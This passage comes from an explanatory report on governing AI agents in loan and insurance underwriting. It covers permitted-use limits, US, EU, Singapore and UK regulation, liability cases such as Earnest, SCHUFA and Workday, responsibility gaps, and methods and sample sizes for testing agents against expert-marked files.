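After enough cases, the lender could let the agent approve loans by itself when the ratio stays above 1.25 under every reasonable treatment of doubtful costs. It could still forbid the agent to decline anyone. If the agent then made the oven mistake, the bakery's file would go to an officer instead of being refused. Forbidding refusals does little to protect the lender from wrong approvals, so the lender would also need to cap the loan amount. Applicants with unusual paperwork would also wait longer than others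 who are no more likely to repay.

For the shop, the insurer can decide what the agent may do based on how wrong the evidence could be. The guidebook's limit of 5,000 square feet is 62.5 percent of the shop's 8,000. Groceries fill one-third of the shop, according to the public description, so even a rough description is good enough here. If it had said "about 60 percent", the area would be 4,800 square feet, and a small error could reverse the answer. A sensible rule might let the agent accept only when the area is no more than 4,000 square feet, a fifth below the limit.

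Life insurance would usually get a stricter grade because the agent would read medical records, and because someone in poor health may struggle to find another insurer.

### What American bank supervisors have issued

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management for American banks. On April 17, 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software not based on such theories. In a footnote, the agencies also leave out generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving".

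Of the twelve steps in the bakery's run, only the owner's credit score clearly involves a model in this sense. The debt service ratio is arithmetic. The mistake was in sorting the payments, which the agent does, so that step falls outside the guidance. The lender may fall outside it too, because the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance to choose controls for tools the guidance does not cover. Even for the models it does cover, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

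Some of the guidance would suit agents well. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. An agent is easier to misuse in this way than a scorecard, because an officer can give it a new kind of application without anyone changing the software. The way the agencies measure importance fits less well. They define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and they judge a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A pilot that handled fifty bakery loans might not matter to a large bank's finances, but a refusal would matter as much to each bakery as it would under a bigger program.

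The OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance. Regulation B still requires lenders to revalidate their scoring systems. The OCC added that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was not among the seven bulletins dated April 24 to June 2 in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

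In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Most of these banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the playbook reaches many lenders to which the federal guidance has little relevance. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that state regulators are beginning to define AI oversight at financial technology companies as well as banks. By mid-November, they were making it part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how firms document their use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

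State attorneys general took their concerns to Congress the week after the playbook appeared. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the attorneys general want lawmakers to take the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies, which had left agents out of their guidance.

The OCC published *Super Intelligence*, its framework for examiners, on November 4, 2026, as Bulletin 2026-54. The title follows an executive order that renamed the field. The framework uses "super intelligence" for what American law had called artificial intelligence, so the term includes an ordinary loan agent. Credit decisioning is the first activity the framework lists among those that examiners may review. The framework groups sixteen components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, and adds an illustrative method for sorting uses into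 risk tiers.

Under the OCC's framework, a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which seems to mean how much deciding and acting passes from people to the system. Uses with higher consequences may call for less autonomy and more direct oversight. AI can add to the credit, compliance and operational risks that banks already manage, so examiners should not treat it as a separate category of risk. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text, so the agency kept its own system at roughly the "recommend" level.

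The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But Morrison Foerster points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider. If the bakery's lender is a national bank, an examiner could ask what the agent may do and how the bank graded it, but could not cite the framework as a rule the bank had broken.

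### Insurance supervisors and Singapore

Insurance supervisors have generally included new forms of AI in their guidance from the start. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued it in some form. It calls for every insurer to have a written program for AI systems that make or support regulated decisions, including underwriting. Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover agents. The bulletin states that existing insurance law applies to decisions insurers make with AI and describes what a regulator may ask to see, but it creates no new law.

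In its bulletin, the NAIC asks insurers to match their controls to the nature of the decision, the possible harm to consumers, how far humans are involved in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome, and how much it relies on outside data and models. The NAIC measures harm by the severity of the economic impact on the consumer. An insurer that followed the bulletin would therefore have to consider how a wrong refusal affects the applicant, whereas a bank that looked only at its own financial risk could largely ignore this.

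The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, which several states began to pilot in 2026. It gives examiners a common set of questions about how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, how its high-risk systems work and what data they use. An insurer that lets an agent accept shops like Maple Street Market would have to decide whether the agent counts as high-risk and be ready to explain why.

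EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance and risk management explains to national supervisors how existing European insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. A system used to underwrite a shop's property insurance would normally fall into this group, whereas systems used for pricing and risk assessment for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk under the Act. EIOPA expects insurers to assess each system's impact and adjust their controls accordingly, with attention to fairness, data, records, explanations, human oversight and security. The opinion adds no new duties, but insurers must already follow the laws it interprets.

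In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises both lenders and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The proposal explicitly covers generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and grade each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses that firm's risk.

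Singapore's use of complexity and the OCC's view that technical sophistication need not determine the grade make sense for different purposes, though they seem to conflict. Complexity affects how likely a mistake is and how hard it is to find, while the consequences determine how much it matters. A complex agent that only drafts internal notes may need careful testing but few restrictions, and a simple program that can release money needs tight restrictions even if it has passed every test.

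### Whether to leave agents out of fixed rules

The federal agencies left agents out of SR 26-2 because the technology is new and changes quickly. The old approach, in which banks validate a model before its first use and test its numerical output against what later happened, fits agents badly. An agent may produce a memo instead of a number, and its vendor may replace the language model several times a year. If a bank had to repeat a full validation after every change, it might delay updates that fix mistakes or treat validation as a formality. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC would let banks base the scope and frequency of their checks on how quickly a system changes and how much its results vary. The OCC also plans to update its framework regularly, which would be harder with a binding rule.

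In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. On this view, the lack of new rules matters less than it seems, because a bank must still lend safely and obey the law whether an employee or an agent reads the file.

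The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 does not settle who governs AI agents, and that records management, procurement, legal, internal audit, risk and compliance must all adapt. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. This is a fair challenge, because when six departments share a task, each may assume that another is doing it.

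The exclusion also gives banks an odd incentive to replace scorecards with agents, which are harder to check but fall outside the guidance. The legal difference is small, since the guidance doesn't bind banks on scorecards either. But a bank's internal reviewers can cite SR 26-2 when they ask for better testing of a scorecard, while for an agent they can cite only the guidance's footnote and, at national banks, the OCC's framework.

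In a separate change that may widen the gap, the OCC and the FDIC set new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement actions in August 2026. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the standards focus examiners on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. A missing permitted use looks like a documentation problem, and wrongly refusing a hundred bakeries would cost a large bank too little to threaten its finances. Examiners might therefore find it hard to criticize either one, and the applicants would have to rely on fair-lending law and their own complaints.

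The speed of change is a strong argument against detailed rules on how to test an agent, but a much weaker one against requiring a firm to write down what the agent may do, grade the use and update both when something changes. The table for the bakery's lender would be the same whichever company's language model the agent ran on. The NAIC's bulletin and Singapore's proposals also show that supervisors can set general expectations that cover agents. There is still little evidence on whether such expectations reduce wrong decisions, so the case for a basic duty rests mainly on its low cost and on how hard it is to check an agent whose limits nobody has written down.

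## Settling who answers for the decision

A permitted use records what an agent may do, but not who must explain the decision to refuse the bakery, correct it and pay for any harm. At least six parties had a part in that decision, and the law deals mainly with the lender.

### The chain behind one refusal

A model developer trained the language model. An agent vendor wrote the prompt, connected the tools and sold the result as a loan agent. Data suppliers provided the owner's credit report and the business register. The lender set the credit policy, one of its managers approved the agent, and a loan officer accepted the agent's recommendation to decline.

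| Party | Controls | Can know | Usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model and when it changes | How well the model reads financial documents in general | The lender's policy |
| Agent vendor | The prompt, the tools and the order of steps | How the agent sorts payments across many lenders' files | Which loans go bad |
| Data supplier | The accuracy of the records it sells | Where each record came from | What the agent concludes from it |
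| Lender | The credit policy, the permitted use and whether to use the agent at all | How often officers overrule the agent, and which loans go bad | What the developer trained the model on |
| Named manager | Approval, staffing and suspension | Error rates and complaints | The contents of most files |
| Reviewer | The result in this one case | Whatever the memo and the file show | Whether the same mistake occurs in other files |

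The officer could have found the oven by opening the bank statements. The vendor might have found the wider pattern in its logs, but it had no reason to look at this bakery. The lender is best placed to connect this case to the pattern, because it can compare officers' corrections across hundreds of files. It also decides whether to keep using the agent. These are practical reasons to hold the lender responsible, apart from any legal ones.

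An insurer's chain is similar and often starts with a broker. If the broker for Maple Street Market had entered the wrong floor area, the agent could have applied the guidebook correctly and still rejected a good shop.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for systems built on language models. It divides the parties involved into model providers, integrators who build on the model, deployers and overseers. In underwriting, the agent vendor is the integrator. The review finds that firms routinely deploy such systems without naming anyone accountable. Many of the studies call for human oversight without stating who reviews a decision, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it.

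### What a lender or insurer is liable for

A firm answers for its decisions, whatever tool it used to make them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

American lenders are in the same position. In *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026), Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, warns that a broker cannot leave compliance to the tool's vendor. He suggests treating an AI agent like a human employee, whose mistakes the firm would also have to answer for. Bank examiners have meanwhile begun asking whether AI vendors and their subcontractors meet the same standards as the banks. The SAFE Act, the federal law on licensing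 mortgage loan officers, does not require a license for an AI loan officer. But Finkelstein (2026) points out in *Wither AI* that other laws and regulators still call for a responsible person.

Even when the lender is liable for the agent's decisions, it has no duty to lend to the bakery, and a refusal based on bad arithmetic is not usually illegal in itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. According to the CFPB, the Act covers commercial as well as personal credit, so it protects the bakery too. The bakery might have a claim if the agent made the oven mistake more often for owners of one ethnic group, or if the refusal letter gave the wrong reasons. If the agent made the mistake equally often for everybody and the letter accurately reported a ratio of 1.15, the bakery would probably have no claim.

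Insurance law has a similar gap. State laws forbid unfair discrimination, and an insurer may have to answer to its regulator for departing from its filed rules, but a shop denied a policy by mistake can rarely sue for it.

### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, announced on July 10, 2025, shows what holding a lender responsible can involve. The agreement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out allegations that Earnest denies and that no court ruled on.

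Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate among borrowers from a given college. The attorney general alleged that this made the model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically declined applicants who did not have at least a green card, without first assessing whether they could repay.

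Other allegations concerned how Earnest's staff used and oversaw its models. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model on approvals and prices, although written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions. Earnest had no standard way to record their reasons. It then designed a second model at least partly to replicate decisions made under the first system, so the new model could have reproduced any arbitrary human judgments. Earnest's policy also required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion met its fair-lending policy, but the officer never received a written certification. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest did not test its models for unequal effects and sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.

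Earnest paid $2.5 million. It also agreed to set up an oversight team with a named chair, keep an inventory of its models, test them every year, and keep a record of each underwriting decision for four years. It must stop using the Cohort Default Rate and the school's rank. It had about eleven months to review its compliance, fix any problems and report back, and must then report annually for three more years. It also may not knowingly let vendors or other third parties acting for it do what the agreement forbids.

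The first refinancing model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen, although the state called this an AI case. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) cites the office's 2024 advisory that existing consumer protection and discrimination law applies to AI. Applying existing law requires no new definition of an agent. However, a settlement is weak legal precedent, and this one shows what one state could obtain from a lender that cooperated, not what a court would have ordered.

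### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties for high-risk AI systems on both the vendor (the "provider") and the firm that uses the system (the "deployer"). High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

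| | Provider, such as the agent vendor | Deployer, such as the lender or insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, document the system, write instructions and assess whether it meets the rules | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights |
| Data | Control the quality of data used to train and test the system | Make sure the data it feeds in are relevant, as far as it controls them |
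| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls |
| Problems | Correct or withdraw the system | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities |

The provider of the high-risk system is whoever builds the loan agent and puts it on the market, which may not be the company that trained the language model. That company has separate duties as the supplier of a general-purpose model. A bank that builds its own agent is therefore the provider even if it uses another company's model. A lender is also the provider if it puts its own name on a vendor's agent or substantially modifies it. A lender can also become a provider by changing a tool's purpose, for example by using a general document reader to judge consumers' creditworthiness.

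These duties have not yet started. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues still give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on July 24, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for these credit and insurance systems. The regulation attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns firms against treating the postponement as a broad pause.

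A system already in use on that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. An agent is likely to change far sooner than a scorecard, but it is unclear whether a new model version counts as a significant design change. If it does, most agents would soon be covered. If it does not, vendors would have a reason to launch before the deadline and then change the agent mainly through model updates.

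The amending regulation also strengthens the duties between firms in the supply chain. Providers must have written agreements with their component suppliers covering the information and technical access the providers need to comply. When a lender takes over the role of provider, the original provider must cooperate with it. Breaches of either duty can now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act applies to any provider that places systems on the EU market, including American vendors, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

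If the bakery were in Europe, its protection could depend on how the owner had registered it. If it were a company, much of its loan decision could fall outside the high-risk category, because a company is not an individual, but the owner's credit score would still be covered. If the owner were a sole trader, the business and the person would be legally the same, so the whole assessment would probably be covered.

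### SCHUFA and the score that decides

European data protection law already applies to some of the suppliers that lenders rely on. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a German woman a loan, and she asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

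The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision by producing a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. EU law allows decisions based solely on automated processing only in certain cases and with safeguards. The court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's final step counted as a decision. The bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the bureau had produced it.

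Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit bureau would probably not be responsible for the bakery's refusal, because the owner's score was only one input and the lender declined because of the debt service ratio. The agent vendor is a closer match to SCHUFA. If the owner were a sole trader and officers accepted nearly every recommendation, the agent's recommendation would effectively be the decision. But SCHUFA produced its scores for its own business, while a vendor that processes files only on the lender's instructions has a different role under data protection law. In that case the lender would probably be responsible for the automated decision, even if an officer signed it.

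### Whether a vendor can be liable too

An American hiring lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, tests whether people can sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) notes that Mobley sued Workday and none of the employers. Federal employment discrimination law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. "Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, not for software that chooses its own steps.

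In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed. She wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024), and Mobley alleges that employers delegated part of it to Workday. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which allege that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley and four other plaintiffs notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. Workday can challenge that grouping after both sides have exchanged more evidence.

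The case is still at an early stage, and no court has found that Workday discriminated or that it was in fact the employers' agent. On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that Workday's software uses signs such as gaps in employment to flag disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its software looks only at job qualifications. In July, the judge refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on the age claim. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the parties were still exchanging evidence.

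Chang argues that a vendor's liability should depend on how much weight its output carries. A company that supplies a candidate database without scoring anyone is only providing a tool, while a vendor whose software rejects people before any employer sees them is an agent. Recommendations fall in between, and Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override them. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download would not be liable, because no employer has delegated anything to it. Workday could object that employers do not control software they cannot inspect. Chang replies that they can still cancel the contract, change the settings or overrule a result. Chang's argument plausibly extends the judge's reasoning, but no appeals court has adopted it.

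Chang's test, like the one in SCHUFA, depends mainly on how far the vendor's customer relies on the output, and little on who formally decides. Under either test, the vendor is more likely to be responsible too if a loan officer approves every output.

Lending law can make a vendor liable in a different way. Regulation B applies to any "creditor", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines as a person who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A vendor whose agent recommends a decision on every application arguably meets this definition. But according to the text reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, one creditor is not liable for another's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before getting involved. A vendor that never looked for bias might rely on this, though it would struggle to argue that it had no notice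 of how its own agent worked.

The larger obstacle is that Regulation B has expressly excluded disparate impact since July 21, 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. Disparate impact was the basis of the surviving federal claims against Workday in 2024. It still counts under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to a briefing published by Mondaq, so a mortgage applicant has a federal route that the bakery lacks. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports that a pending lawsuit seeks to overturn the Regulation B change. Unless the lawsuit succeeds, someone suing a lender or vendor under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would probably have to show that the agent treated people differently because of a protected trait. The MortarBench models that picked out transfers from people with non-English names might provide such evidence, but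 it is unclear how a court would look for intent in a language model.

The Workday case also shows how hard it may be to learn what a vendor knew. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the court ruled in June 2026 that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it. A lender that wants to see such data should therefore ask for it before signing the contract.

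Some plaintiffs have also sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit bureaus. Job applicants brought such a claim in January 2026 against Eightfold, which recommends candidates to recruiters. An underwriting vendor that gathers information about individuals and sells assessments of them could face the same kind of claim.

### Colorado's AI law and Britain's named managers

In the United States, Colorado came closest to the EU's approach. Its 2024 AI law would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems used for important decisions, including lending and insurance. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, drops the duty of care and relies mainly on disclosure. A firm that had planned for the first law would have had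 to start again, whereas the consumer protection law behind the Earnest settlement had been in place for decades.

Britain assigns responsibility to named individuals. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can take action against the manager personally, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no separate post for AI, so at larger firms responsibility for it usually falls to the executives in charge of operations and risk.

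This makes it hard for departments to shift responsibility to one another, but the manager answers only for failing to take reasonable steps, not for every mistake an agent makes. The regime applies only to firms that the financial regulators authorize, and lending to a limited company does not by itself require authorization in Britain. The regime would therefore cover a bank that refused the bakery, but might not cover a specialist business lender.

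### Moving the cost by contract and insurance

A contract between the lender and the vendor cannot take away the bakery's right to sue the lender, because the bakery never signed it. It can only determine whether the lender recovers its money from the vendor, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise by one firm to cover certain losses of the other. Chang argues that the law should hold whoever actually makes the decision liable and then let firms divide the cost, as Workday already does with more than 10,000 customers.

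This works less well when the vendor has more bargaining power than the lender or little money to pay claims. Software contracts often limit the vendor's total liability to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Suppose a lender pays $100,000 a year for its agent, and the agent wrongly refuses 100 sound businesses. If each loan would have earned about $20,000 in interest, the lender has lost $2 million, before subtracting its own costs. It could recover at most 5 percent of that under the cap, and probably nothing if lost interest counts as lost profit. A lender can negotiate a higher cap for regulatory and discrimination claims, but a small vendor whose agent made the same mistake at forty lenders could not pay them all.

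Insurers have the same worry, because one faulty model could lead hundreds of policyholders to claim at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The exclusions probably matter little to the bakery's lender, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, which a refused loan does not cause.

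Exclusions in professional liability and directors' and officers' policies matter more. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for these policies that removes cover for claims based on almost any use of AI. If the bakery's lender had a policy with this exclusion, it might have no cover for a discrimination claim even though an officer made the final decision, because the officer relied on an agent's memo. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

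A lender should therefore check the vendor's indemnity, the cap on that indemnity and the lender's own insurance policy together. The indemnity is worth little if the vendor's insurance excludes AI and the vendor has no other money to pay it. Indemnities and insurance can compensate the lender, but they don't get the bakery its loan.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. On his account, we hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions by fixing its rules in advance. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up such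 machines or accept that it cannot fairly blame anyone for some of their actions.

The refusal of the bakery's loan fits part of this argument. Nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to treat an oven as a yearly cost, the developer had never heard of the bakery, and the vendor could not have predicted this mistake. But most loan agents do not learn from each file as they work. Their behavior changes mainly when someone at a firm chooses to change the prompt, the tools or the model.

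The people involved could not have predicted that the agent would misread the bakery's oven purchase that week, but they could easily have predicted that it would sometimes mistake a one-off payment for a recurring one, since a leading model did so in MortarBench. A lender that tested its agent on fifty old files with large one-off purchases would probably have found the problem. If it skipped the test, it had enough control to be responsible for the result, just as a restaurant is responsible for food poisoning without knowing which customer will get sick.

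The argument is stronger if the model developer changed the model overnight and the agent began to misclassify ovens the next morning. Nobody at the lender knew about the change, and the developer did not know how it would affect loans. Yet the lender had agreed to a service that could change without notice, so this gap comes partly from the contract. An unforeseeable mistake could still occur after careful testing, but it would be much rarer than people imply when they say "the AI did it".

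The usual legal reply, that there is no gap because the firm is liable, works only when there is a legal claim. In those cases, companies already answer for employees whose thoughts they cannot read, and liability without fault does not require anyone to have predicted the harm. But if the agent makes the oven mistake equally for everyone, the bakery probably has no claim, even though it should have received the loan. The gap is then in the law's protection against careless refusals, and it would exist even if a loan officer had made the mistake without software.

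### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a nearly opposite problem, in which the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control. Elish argues that this can protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots had to fly manually in confusing conditions with little recent practice. Accounts of the crash often emphasized their errors over the design that had left them in that position.

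The loan officer is the obvious crumple zone in the bakery's case. The officer received a tidy memo with a ratio of 1.15, had perhaps 20 minutes for the file and clicked "decline". If the bakery later complains, the record will show that a named person approved a wrong decision. The lender can then retrain or discipline the officer and keep using the agent unchanged, so the next officer will get the same kind of memo.

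The law's focus on the firm does not solve this, because Elish is writing about blame, and a firm that pays a settlement can still blame its staff. In the Earnest agreement, by contrast, the attorney general treated allegations about individual underwriters' judgments as failures of the company's policies and controls, and the settlement released the employees as well as the company from the state's civil claims. A private lender dealing with one complaint would have less reason to look beyond the officer.

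Elish's argument does not excuse every reviewer, because responsibility depends on what the person could see and do at the time. If the memo had listed the $4,000 oven as a doubtful cost and the officer had ignored it, it would be fair to hold the officer responsible.

| What happened | Who should answer for it inside the chain |
|---|---|
| The memo flagged the oven and the officer ignored it | The officer |
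| The memo left the oven out, and nobody had required it to list large payments | The manager who approved the agent |
| Officers had reported the same mistake before, and nothing changed | The manager, and the vendor if the lender had told it |
| The vendor changed the agent without the notice its contract required | The vendor, to the lender |
| The lender never tested one-off purchases | The lender's management |

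In every row, the lender still answers to the bakery. The table only lists who in the chain must explain the mistake and fix its cause. A lender that agrees on such a list before deployment has to decide which mistakes its officers can realistically catch, and it may find that it has made them responsible for mistakes they cannot see.

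## Testing the agent before and during use

A bank can validate the owner's credit score by comparing old scores with what borrowers later repaid. An agent is harder to test because testers have to check the whole twelve-step run as well as its parts.

Repayment results also come too late to help much in testing the agent. The bakery's loan would run for five years, and the language model may have changed before the first borrowers default. Lenders must therefore rely mainly on comparing the agent's work with that of experienced underwriters. This shows whether the agent follows the lending policy, but not whether the policy leads to good loans.

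A test run must not mail a letter or pull a real credit report, so testers replace the agent's tools with stand-ins that return stored answers. The stand-ins also keep the evidence available to the agent the same from one run to the next.

### Checking each step against expert-marked files

To prepare a test, two underwriters separately write down the right answer for each step of the same past files, and a third settles their disagreements. For step 4 of the bakery's run, they would label every payment as a regular cost or a one-off purchase. The test uses a random sample of files to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes in ordinary use, and a separate set of hard cases, such as businesses with large one-off purchases, to find where it makes them.

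Testers should count each kind of mistake separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide the one that matters. If the marked files contain 2,000 regular payments and 40 one-off purchases, an agent that called every payment regular would be right 98 percent of the time but would miss every one-off purchase. In MortarBench, Toles and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro included at least one wrong transaction in 36.7 percent of the questions that asked for a list, but never left out a right one.

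Testers also have to choose the input for each step. Giving step 9 the correct cash flow of $27,000 tests only the arithmetic, which the agent gets right. Testers can see how the mistake at step 4 leads to the refusal by letting the agent use its own figure of $23,000.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) reports a test of a prototype on real corporate loan files at Erste Bank in Austria. The prototype uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to turn the bank's lending policy into separate rules, then checks an application against each one. Voboril ran the rule-extraction step five times. The runs produced 37 different rules, of which 33 appeared every time, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical.

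For the second part, Voboril used 11 applications with 13 known exceptions to the policy, and the prototype caught 11 of them. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as met because the application mentioned the exception. In the other, it could not determine whether a list of covenants (promises a borrower makes, such as keeping to certain financial ratios) belonged to the new loan or an old one. The prototype also found exceptions that the bank's staff had overlooked. But it raised false alarms, and Voboril did not count them all because that would have taken too much expert time. Without a full count, a bank can't tell how much work the tool would save.

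### How many files a test needs

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen files. Its true error rate could still be about 1 percent. If the true rate is p and mistakes are independent, the chance of 300 clean files in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that fits the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

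A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of files.

| Files without a mistake | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For a lender with 5,000 applications a year, an error rate of 1 percent means 50 wrong decisions. The limit is much higher for smaller groups. If only 30 of the 300 files contain a large one-off purchase, finding no errors in those 30 still allows an error rate of up to 9.5 percent for businesses like the bakery. A single mistake in the 300 files raises the overall limit to about 1.6 percent.

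### Testing the whole run

Careful tests of an agent's parts can leave the agent as a whole almost untested. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that sends each request to a default-prediction model, a policy search or a database query, then assembles the evidence for a person to decide. Tiwari used 1,345,310 loans from the online lender Lending Club, training the prediction model on loans from 2007 to 2016, tuning it on 2017 loans and testing it on 2018 loans. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model rated the defaulter as riskier 71 percent of the time. At the chosen cutoff, it flagged 65 percent of the defaulters, but also 34 percent of the borrowers who repaid.

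The CredWise data also show why late outcomes are a problem. Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off. This probably explains why there are 169,300 loans from 2017 but only 56,311 from 2018, since many 2018 loans would still have been running. If so, the test set contains too many loans that ended early.

The tests of CredWise's agent parts were far smaller. The router sent 43 of 45 requests to the right place, and the best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. All six database queries worked, but six successes in six tries are compatible with a true error rate of 39 percent. Only one applicant went through the whole system, and that test checked only whether the expected evidence was present, so it didn't measure the system's reliability.

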